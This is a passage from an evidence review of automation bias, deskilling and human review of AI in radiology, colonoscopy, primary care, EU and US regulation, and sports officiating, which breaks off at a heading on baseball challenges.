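In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This could be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule advice. The experiments covered many kinds of work, so the average is a poor predictor of results in any particular clinic.

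The healthcare literature can look much more favourable, mainly because it usually compares clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and classed the findings of 121 as positive, and most of these findings concern that comparison. Of 67 diagnostic studies that made it, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. The other 31 can show that AI helps clinicians, but not that a clinician's review improves on the AI's own performance. Strong and colleagues also cite a synthesis of 52 clinical studies in which it was uncommon for a clinician and AI together to outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

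### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining their judgement with the AI's, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and an AI prediction costs nothing, and varied the cost of missing a condition.

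For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If misses are costly enough, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The AI would decide the cases where it was confident, because it was more accurate there than even radiologists who saw its prediction. Cases where it was uncertain would go to radiologists, who did better on them without seeing its prediction.

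RSNA (2025) reports on an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue for a similar separation of roles. Rajpurkar also worked on the experiment with 227 radiologists, so the editorial is not independent support. Dividing the cases would not suit every hospital. The calculation treats one condition at a time, but an X-ray that clearly shows no pneumonia may show a broken rib. Radiologists who know that they receive only the hard cases may also start to read them differently, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. If no radiologist reads the cases that go to the AI, the hospital will need to check a sample of them to notice when the AI starts to fail.

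The best division of cases between radiologists and AI will also change. The algorithm in the experiment dates from 2019 and saw only the X-ray. A newer one that also used the patient's history would remove some of the radiologists' advantage. Better training could have the opposite effect. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment correctly.

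Software has replaced the specialist's reading in one narrow task. Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous system screened 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage, with no specialist checking its results at the clinic. It caught 87% of those with damage and cleared 91% of those without it. Such a system is most useful where the alternative is no screening. The trial doesn't rule out that a specialist's review would have improved the results.

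### Trials with real patients

Breast screening offers the strongest evidence from ordinary care. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support, in which software scored each examination and most needed only one radiologist. Sánchez gives the final results:

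| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The second row is the most relevant to automation bias. If radiologists had often missed cancers they would otherwise have caught because the software didn't flag them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. There were slightly fewer, which could be chance, but the trial ruled out a large increase. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because the software did, but the extra cancers found with AI support at least made up for them.

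The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening round. The rest of the extra cancers may have been ones that the next screening would have caught or that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

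*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes a British trial in which AI replaced the second reader. Accuracy was equivalent, and humans did 46% less reading. Supporters of augmentation and supporters of replacement can both cite these trials, since software replaced one radiologist's reading and assisted or backed up another's. In both trials a radiologist remained accountable, so neither supports screening by AI alone. Replacing a reading also need not mean replacing a radiologist, because Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and hospitals could use the time saved to see more patients.

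Primary care is a harder test because doctors see many different illnesses and most patients recover anyway. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers to use electronic records with or without a language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of family doctors. The model checked what officers entered and automatically displayed advice, which they could ignore.

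Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Expert reviewers rated the officers' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when the officers had the model.

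The trial also provides rare evidence of how clinicians respond to advice at work. A panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert, its most serious warning about what an officer had entered. The panel rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases.

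These totals limit how much of the problem could be automation bias. Even if officers had followed all 42 pieces of unsafe advice, commission errors would be only a small part of the 716. Subtracting all 82 cases in which the advice was not rated safe and all 195 in which officers followed it fully leaves at least 439 in which they unjustifiably failed to follow all of the safe advice. Under-reliance was therefore much more common than harmful deference, at least after red alerts. The panel did not review 1,000 cases in which the model gave no alert, so the figures provide little evidence about omission errors.

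Such errors might also explain why officers with the model identified fewer patients as being at risk of type 2 diabetes, since they may have left the task to the software. But Agweyu and colleagues tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The reviewer in law

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, and override the output. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no general two-person rule for medical systems, and it sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

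Under *Article 113*, as amended in 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The law firm CMS lists medical devices in the second group.

Under US law, software that meets four criteria is not regulated as a medical device, so it does not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the fourth criterion requires that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images fail a different criterion, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, so clot detectors and mammogram tools are not exempt, however easy they are to check.

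The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued on 6 January. In the earlier version, the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA doubts whether clinicians can independently review advice when a decision is time-critical, but does not define "time-critical".

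The fourth criterion depends on whether a clinician can check a recommendation. The trials suggest that clinicians who can do so may still fail to improve on it. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had the image, an explanation of the AI and no time limit, but still combined its predictions poorly with their own judgement. A regulator that wanted evidence that clinician review works as a safeguard could ask how many wrong recommendations reviewers corrected and how many right ones they overturned.

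### The same argument in sports science

Sports scientists mostly take the augmentation side, but with less evidence. Dergaa, Barbaria and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous artificial intelligence agents in sports science*, propose software that would monitor athletes continuously and act without waiting for a coach to open a dashboard. They argue that qualified practitioners must still have the final say, because AI lacks clinical judgement and cannot adapt to unusual circumstances. They make an exception for people with no access to an expert, for whom automated advice may be better than none.

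Their own example shows how hard it can be to keep that final say. An athlete's heart rate stays unusually low during hard intervals, so the software makes the remaining intervals easier and notifies the coach. The coach can object, but only after the session has changed. This is closer to dividing the work than to assisting with it, since the software makes the immediate decision and the coach reviews it later.

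Dergaa and colleagues found no peer-reviewed research on fully autonomous systems of this kind in sports science, so their case for keeping practitioners in charge rests on argument and on the weaknesses of current chatbots. Testing that case would require the same three-way comparison as in medicine, with coaches alone, software alone, and both together making decisions about similar athletes. The reference standard would be harder to establish than in medicine, where a biopsy can confirm a cancer, because nobody learns whether a rested player would have been injured by playing.

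## What hospital records show over months and years

Hospital records cover much longer periods than the experiments because departments keep alerts and signed reports for years. However, they rarely include an independent record of the right answer, so they can show that clinicians agree with an aid more often over time without showing why.

### Five years of lung-clot alerts

The most detailed long-term record covers the lung-clot software. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues collected 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read at eight sites of one hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The three largest sites, with 75% of the scans, switched on the software in August and September 2019, and the other five followed between July 2020 and July 2022. The researchers used a language-processing program to extract each diagnosis from the radiologist's written report. The software's developer supplied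 its output for 53,880 of the 62,915 scans done after the rollout.

In the first year, radiologists reported no clot in almost 30% of the scans where the software had detected one. By the second year this had fallen to about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the software detected no clot, radiologists reported one in 2% to 3% of scans throughout. Scans from the emergency department alone showed the same two patterns.

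The steady 2% to 3% rate of disagreement with negative results is weak evidence about omission errors. Suppose the software misses a clot in 1.5% of the scans it doesn't flag, as in the earlier calculation with pooled accuracy figures. If radiologists caught two-thirds of those clots at first and only one-third later, the disagreement rate would fall by half a percentage point. That drop could fit within the observed range, so a serious loss of vigilance could go undetected.

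The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. Even after five years, though, some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Some of this spread is chance, because many radiologists saw very few flags. After the rollout, the median radiologist read 5.4 scans a month and the software flagged 10.7% of scans, or about seven flags a year. A radiologist who rejects 12% of flags in the long run has a 41% chance of rejecting none out of seven.

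Female radiologists accepted 88% of flags and male radiologists accepted 82%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the researchers compared several characteristics, so it may be due to chance. Acceptance did not vary clearly with radiologists' years of experience or the number of scans they read.

The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered the cursor over the key image behind a flag. The quarter who hovered least did so for 8% of flags on average and the quarter who hovered most for 45%, yet both groups accepted 81% of flags. The second-highest quarter hovered for 26% and accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who hover least bypass the alerts and trust their own reading, while those who hover most examine the software's evidence and find reasons to reject it. But hovering is a poor measure of checking, since a radiologist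 can study the scan without hovering over the key image.

The software was meant to reorder the queue before anyone opened a scan, but for the median radiologist, 99.7% of cases were already open when the notification arrived. Many radiologists may therefore have started to form a view before they saw the advice. The 99.7% figure may not apply to the clot flags specifically, because the 148 radiologists in this part of the data received about 104,000 notifications, an average of 702 each, while the software flagged only about 5,700 scans in the study.

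#### Workload and patient outcomes

The average radiologist's monthly volume of these scans almost doubled after the rollout, from 5.3 to 10.4, while the average time from order to diagnosis hardly changed (3.6 hours before, 3.7 after). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that the software improved the workflow without making radiologists rush. However, most of those hours may be spent waiting for the scanner or for a radiologist, so the measure cannot show whether radiologists spent less time looking at each scan.

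If attention moves elsewhere under pressure, radiologists should reject fewer flags when they are busy. Night shifts produced more than twice as many scans as day shifts, and radiologists rejected 15.4% of flags at night and 18.5% during the day. The difference fits the theory but could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and each radiologist's workload also depends on how many are on duty. Rejection rates were about the same on weekends and weekdays.

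Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a difference of more than five standard errors, while deaths within a year barely changed, from 11.7% to 11.8%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe patient mortality as roughly unchanged, which is true only of the one-year figure. The later patients included many more emergency cases, and the Covid-19 pandemic began during the rollout, so we cannot tell from this rough comparison whether the software did any harm.

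Second scans provide a partial check on whether the radiologist or the software was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The table covers the patients in this smaller group whose radiologist and software disagreed on the first scan.

| First scan | Second scan: neither finds a clot | Second scan: both find a clot | Second scan: only the radiologist finds a clot |
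|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist rejected a flag | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| Radiologist reported a clot without a flag | 54% | 15% | 31% |

The 31% in the first row might be clots that radiologists had wrongly dismissed. But these percentages imply only about 26 patients in the first row and 48 in the second. The second scan also cannot show whether a clot was present at the first, because treatment may have cleared a clot or a new one may have formed in between. Patients who return for another scan are probably the ones who are not recovering, so they do not represent the other patients well.

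### Why more agreement does not show more bias

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the fall in rejected flags could reflect either learning or automation bias. Their records cannot distinguish the two. Suppose the software raises 100 flags a year, of which 12 are wrong. In year one, radiologists reject 30 flags, 11 wrong and 19 right. In year two, they reject only 12 flags.

| | Year one | Year two if they learned | Year two if bias grew |
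|---|---|---|---|
| Flags rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong flags rejected (out of 12) | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Right flags rejected (out of 88) | 19 | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong-advice acceptance | 1 in 12 | 1 in 12 | 8 in 12 |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Errors on flagged scans | 20 | 2 | 16 |

A hospital that records only the flag and the radiologist's report would see 12 rejections whether the radiologists learned or their bias grew. If they learned, they still reject 11 of the 12 false alarms and have almost stopped dismissing real clots. If their bias grew, they now accept eight false alarms, up from one.

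Better results for patients would not rule out bias either. In the last column, radiologists have become much worse at telling right flags from wrong ones, yet their total errors fall from 20 to 16. Missed clots fall from 19 to eight, while diagnoses of clots that do not exist rise from one to eight. Missed clots are usually more dangerous than false diagnoses, so patients could be better off overall even though the radiologists' review became a less useful safeguard.

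### Explanations other than learning or bias

The example assumes that 12 flags are wrong in both years. If fewer flags are wrong in the second year, the rejection rate can fall even though the radiologists respond to flags as they did before. Suppose they always reject 80% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones. With 33 wrong flags out of 100, they would reject about 30. With nine wrong flags out of 100, they would reject about 12. A software update that removed most false alarms could produce the whole decline.

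The developer changed the product during the study, integrating it more closely with the radiologists' queue and image viewer. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say its core functionality remained consistent, but they do not report its error rate for each year. The pooled accuracy figures are not a substitute for those rates, because in the earlier example they implied flags on 21% of scans, twice the share this product flagged.

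A better interface could also reduce recorded rejections directly. A radiologist who signs a report without noticing an alert appears in the data as having rejected the flag. If early alerts were easy to miss, some of the 30% recorded as rejections may have been alerts that radiologists never noticed, and making the alerts more visible would have looked like growing deference.

The mix of patients can change how often radiologists reject the software's flags, because false alarms make up a larger share of flags when clots are rare. If software catches 88% of clots and correctly clears 98% of other scans, 23% of its flags are wrong when 7% of scans contain a clot, and 12% are wrong when 14% do. Radiologists' monthly rate of clot diagnoses varied between 7% and 14%, but it showed no lasting rise that could explain a lasting fall in rejections.

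A shift towards emergency patients explains even less. Their share of scans rose from 56% before the rollout to 75% after it, but radiologists rejected flags at similar rates on emergency scans (15.9%) and other scans (17.2%). Even a complete switch from other scans to emergency scans would lower the rejection rate by only about one percentage point. The emergency patients themselves could still have changed, especially as the first year of the rollout included the start of the pandemic.

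The records include 389 radiologists in total, 309 before the rollout and 187 after it, so only 107 can have worked in both periods and 80 of the 187 were new. People who have never read these scans without the software may accept its flags more readily, but turnover is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If the original staff had kept rejecting 30% of flags and the newcomers rejected 5%, the 80 newcomers would have had to read 72% of the flagged scans to bring the average down to 12%.

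The set of hospitals in the average also changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues count years from the first rollout in 2019, so the later averages include hospitals that had only just received the software. They also mention that a hospital may encourage radiologists to agree with flags, and that radiologists may worry about being sued if they dismiss a flag that turns out to be right. Either pressure would increase deference without changing what radiologists believed about the scan.

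Some evidence suggests that the radiologists' readiness to accept flags did not change much. If the software had kept flagging 10.7% of scans and radiologists had gone from accepting 70% of flags to 88%, they would have diagnosed clots in about two more scans per 100. But the monthly rate of diagnoses did not discernibly change during or after the rollout. The researchers may have given small and large sites equal weight in the yearly averages, which could explain part of the mismatch. Otherwise, the software or the patients probably changed too.

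### Colonoscopy without the software

Records can reveal deskilling more directly if clinicians sometimes work without the aid, as they do in colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Detection software marks possible polyps on the live video, and a clinic can switch it off. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

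In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

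The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when such software was on.

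This would be deskilling, not automation bias, because the doctors had no advice to follow on the days without the software. But doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience seem less likely to have lost a skill in three months than to have changed how they pay attention, for example by waiting for a marker that will not appear.

Another possible explanation is that the patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. The later patients were slightly younger, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in each period, which limits how well statistical adjustment can account for differences between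 the groups.

The results with the software also suggest that the patients changed. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% unaided in the first period. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would be lower both with and without the software. Deskilling could produce the same pattern if the software made up for only part of the lost skill, but after adjustment the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant.

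The decline also varied between centres and between doctors. It was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean. A centre that happens to have an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and that of the 14 men from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the later unaided examinations but accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Because so much of the decline came from five people, something unrelated to AI could have affected the result.

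Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, points out in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It was also unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to go with or without the software. Zhou adds that the overall unaided detection rate of 25.7% was well below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

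Other critics accept the decline but dispute what it means. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, call it "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who have reliable software may spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This shift is harmless only while the software works, so they recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without it separately and schedule regular practice with it turned off. In their published reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and say trials should now establish whether the effect is real.

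### Later evidence on unaided skill

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not a laboratory confirmed that it was an adenoma.

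| | Unaided, before | Unaided, after or between AI use | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, all experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norwegian doctors, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norwegian doctors, less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means the doctors found polyps less often after using the software. Both Norwegian confidence intervals exclude a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. When researchers measured unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may be temporary.

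The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little opportunity to become dependent on the software. It did not improve their detection rate while they were using it (26.7%, compared with 28.3% before), and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked using it. The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, but they were still learning during the trial, which could have concealed a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

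A larger Japanese study has the same problem. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving on examinations without the software, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a "reassuring signal". The result counts against a general decline, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and they might have improved more without the software.

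Training with the software may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors after they had started working independently. Those who had trained with AI detection scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. Six doctors are too few to rule out differences in ability or teaching as the cause, but the result is the opposite of what people worried about trainees would expect.

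Budzyń and colleagues also raised a broader concern about trials of this software. If using it makes doctors worse when it is off, trials that compare their results with and without it will exaggerate its benefit. In the Polish centres, the software seemed to improve detection, which was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it over the same three months, but both rates were below the earlier unaided rate.

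A much larger American study is less exposed to this problem because it compared whole facilities. It covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in hospitals for US veterans, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted the software and fell slightly at those that did not. Doctors at the comparison facilities were not switching the software on and off, so deskilling is unlikely to explain the gap. The study does not show how the doctors who used the software would have performed without it.

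### Editing AI-drafted reports

Some studies follow the same readers through several sessions, a period longer than the short experiments but shorter than the years covered by hospital records. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, Hong and colleagues gave five radiologists 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches. A language model drafted a report on each X-ray, and the radiologist could approve the draft unchanged or edit it.

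Reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds per X-ray, and the share of drafts that radiologists approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Growing automation bias could explain both changes, but so could practice. The radiologists were new to the editing task, and they may have become quicker at it or stopped rewording sentences that were already correct.

A change in the mix of normal and abnormal X-rays probably cannot explain the 5.6-point rise in overall acceptance. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, radiologists approved 68.9% of drafts unedited when the X-ray was normal and 52.6% when it was abnormal. At those rates, the share of normal X-rays would have had to be about 34 points higher in the last batch than in the first to produce the rise.

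Hong and colleagues say that the radiologists' greater willingness to approve drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. They caution that the changes, though statistically significant, may be too small to matter in practice. The overall approval rate does not show whether the radiologists approved more drafts with errors.

### Signs of falling deference

Evidence that clinicians defer less over time is scarcer. The clearest example comes from the radiologists who rejected lung-clot flags most often. At the 95th percentile, the rejection rate fell from about 65% at the start to 30% in year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. Rates at the 75th and 90th percentiles also partly rebounded. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then returned to judging more independently.

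But different radiologists can be the most sceptical each year, so these percentiles do not track individuals. They also depend heavily on radiologists who saw few flags. Over the whole period after the rollout, the quarter of radiologists with the lowest volume read about seven scans each, so most of them saw one flag or none. A radiologist who sees one flag in a year and rejects it has a rejection rate of 100%. The rebound could simply mean that more low-volume radiologists were reading scans in the later years. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same high-volume radiologists from year to year.

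Long-running records come from hospitals that kept the aid, so they may also miss the places where deference fell most. A department where doctors increasingly ignore an aid has little reason to pay for it for five years. Zhou describes a Stanford unit that stopped using colonoscopy software after a three-month trial found no significant improvement in detection.

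## What sports officiating records show

Hospital records rarely contain an independent measure of the right answer, and many clinicians see an aid's alert only a few times a year. Both problems are smaller in sport. Cameras measure where a tennis ball lands or where a baseball crosses the plate, and officials make the same kind of call again and again. According to Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, a Major League Baseball umpire works behind home plate in about 28 regular-season games a year and must call about 150 pitches in a typical game. That makes about 4,200 calls a season.

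Hawk-Eye, the camera system that tennis adopted in 2006, has a reported average error of 3.6 millimetres, about a twentieth of the ball's width. It records every bounce, including those that no player disputes, so researchers can count mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. Disagreements between a line judge and Hawk-Eye are also easier to interpret than disagreements in medicine, because the judge has no private information that affects whether the ball was in.

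Officials work with technology in several different ways, and the differences matter for what the records can show.

| Setting | What the official knows before the final decision | Who has the last word | Measured right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, pitchside monitor | A video assistant's recommendation | The referee | No |
| Tennis with challenges | Only that a player may challenge the call | The tracking system, if a player challenges | Yes |
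| Major League Baseball, 2026 | Only that a player may challenge the call | The tracking system, if a player challenges | Yes |
| US minor-league games with automated calls, 2021–2023 | The system's call, through an earpiece | The umpire, who could overrule an obvious mistake | Yes |
| Korean baseball since 2024 | The system's call, through an earpiece | The tracking system | Yes |

Officials in the second and third rows make their calls without advice, so any change in those calls is a response to being checked.

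### Football referees at the monitor

Premier League referees who go to the pitchside monitor nearly always change their decision. Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, used match reports to study all 1,520 matches from the 2021/22 to 2024/25 seasons. They found 250 reviews at the monitor. In five, the referee had not seen the original incident, so had no decision to change. In the other 245, referees changed their decision 233 times (95.1%) and kept it 12 times.

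Video assistants are supposed to send referees to the monitor only when they suspect a clear error or a serious missed incident. Walker and colleagues cite a study by Spitz and colleagues of 2,195 matches in 13 countries, in which video assistants made 9,732 checks. Only 795 of them, about one in 12, led to a review at the monitor. If the assistants filter well, most of the decisions that reach the monitor should change, so a high rate of changes doesn't necessarily mean that referees are rubber-stamping the assistants' advice.

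The study had no independent reference standard for how often the assistants were right, so it can't establish how much of the 95.1% acceptance rate was undue deference. If the assistants were right in 95% of cases, referees could have accepted every right recommendation and rejected almost every wrong one. If the assistants were right in only 80% of cases, 49 of the 245 recommendations were wrong. Referees rejected at most 12 of those, so they accepted at least 37, or 76%.

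A reference standard is hard to create for fouls and handballs because the laws leave room for judgement. Spitz and colleagues had panels of five to ten referees judge incidents and left out those on which the panel disagreed. By that standard, the share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% to 98.3% with video assistance. Leaving out the ambiguous incidents makes the standard more reliable but also removes the cases in which a referee might be most inclined to accept the video assistant's view.

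Walker and colleagues found no significant effect of season, but referees kept only 12 reviewed decisions over four seasons, so a large change in deference in either direction could have gone undetected. The odds of a referee keeping a decision were 6.4 times as high in 2022/23 as in 2024/25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 56. The researchers also assumed that the video assistant had asked for every review, because the match reports did not record who had.

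Even clear evidence that referees accepted bad recommendations would not establish automation bias, because the recommendations come from a human colleague. Garretsen and colleagues studied video assistants in the top Dutch league between 2019 and 2021. Younger, less experienced and lower-ranked assistants recommended more interventions, and referees were more likely to dismiss their recommendations. Referees may have been deferring to rank. But assistants who recommend more interventions probably also send more doubtful cases, which referees would be right to dismiss more often. Without a record of the right decisions, the two explanations are hard to separate.

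### Tennis officials under review

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how tennis officials' calls changed once players could challenge them. They used Hawk-Eye records from 698 men's singles matches between 2005 and 2008. Of these, 109 were at tournaments where the cameras were running but players could not yet challenge. Under the challenge system, each player had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if Hawk-Eye upheld the call.

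The records gave the location of each bounce but not the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred the calls from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out and the player who hit it went on to win the point, the officials must have called it in. The researchers used separate records of challenges to recover calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned. The line judges and chair umpire never saw Hawk-Eye's result before making a call.

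Officials became more inclined to call close balls in. For balls landing up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls landing up to 20 millimetres inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Neither change is statistically significant on its own under the researchers' most cautious test (p = 0.052 and p = 0.26). The evidence for a shift comes from comparing the two sides of the line. The change in the error rate just outside the line exceeded the average change across the first 40 millimetres inside it by 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

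Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding the mistake that is more awkward to correct. When Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the challenger wins the point. When it overturns an "out" call, the rally has already stopped, and the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. Players can dispute that decision too, so an official in doubt has a reason to let play continue.

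Officials shifted towards mistaken "in" calls, even though these were more likely to be overturned. Within 100 millimetres of the line, challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. A simple wish to avoid being overruled would therefore not explain the shift. Officials may have disliked the argument after a reversal more than the reversal itself. They may also have preferred a mistake that Hawk-Eye could correct cleanly, which would be a sensible way to use the system.

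The table gives the unadjusted number of wrong calls per 100 balls that landed within 100 millimetres of the line.

| | Without review | With review, initial call | With review, after challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball out, called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball in, called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| All wrong calls | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Challenges corrected only 3.4 of the 12.5 initial mistakes. The officials' own calls had also improved slightly. After adjustment for the ball's location and speed, the score and the type of match, the initial error rate was 1.1 points lower with review (standard error 0.8). There is therefore no evidence that officials became less accurate overall because they expected Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes.

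The error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%, on serves that landed within 20 millimetres of the line, but fell by 1.7 points on serves that landed between 20 and 100 millimetres away. There were about four times as many serves in the second group, so the two changes cancelled out. Officials may have taken less care over serves that they could barely judge anyway, or they may have taken just as much care but changed whether they tended to call uncertain serves in or out. The records don't measure effort, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

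Calls also changed within matches. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, officials became more likely to make the opposite call on later close balls. The adjustment was larger after a mistaken "out" call, by 8.9 points for each additional reversal (p = 0.032). This fits the idea that officials particularly disliked stopping a rally by mistake. However, players choose when to challenge, so the matches and moments with reversals may differ in other ways.

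The shift towards "in" also seems to have grown. It was larger from the second half of 2007 through 2008 than in the first 18 months of challenges. On balls within 20 millimetres of the line, the share that officials called in fell by 0.6 points a month before challenges were introduced and rose by 0.6 points a month afterwards. Growing familiarity with the system could explain this, but so could any other gradual change in officiating. The data did not identify individual officials, so the researchers could not follow the same people over time.

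The main weakness of the comparison is that nearly all the matches without challenges came before those with them, and the mix of tournaments changed. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the 14.5-point difference fell to 10.2 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.15). Television viewers could already see Hawk-Eye replays before 2006, so the study measures the effect of adding challenges and immediate public reversals to the scrutiny officials already faced.

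### Baseball's challenge system

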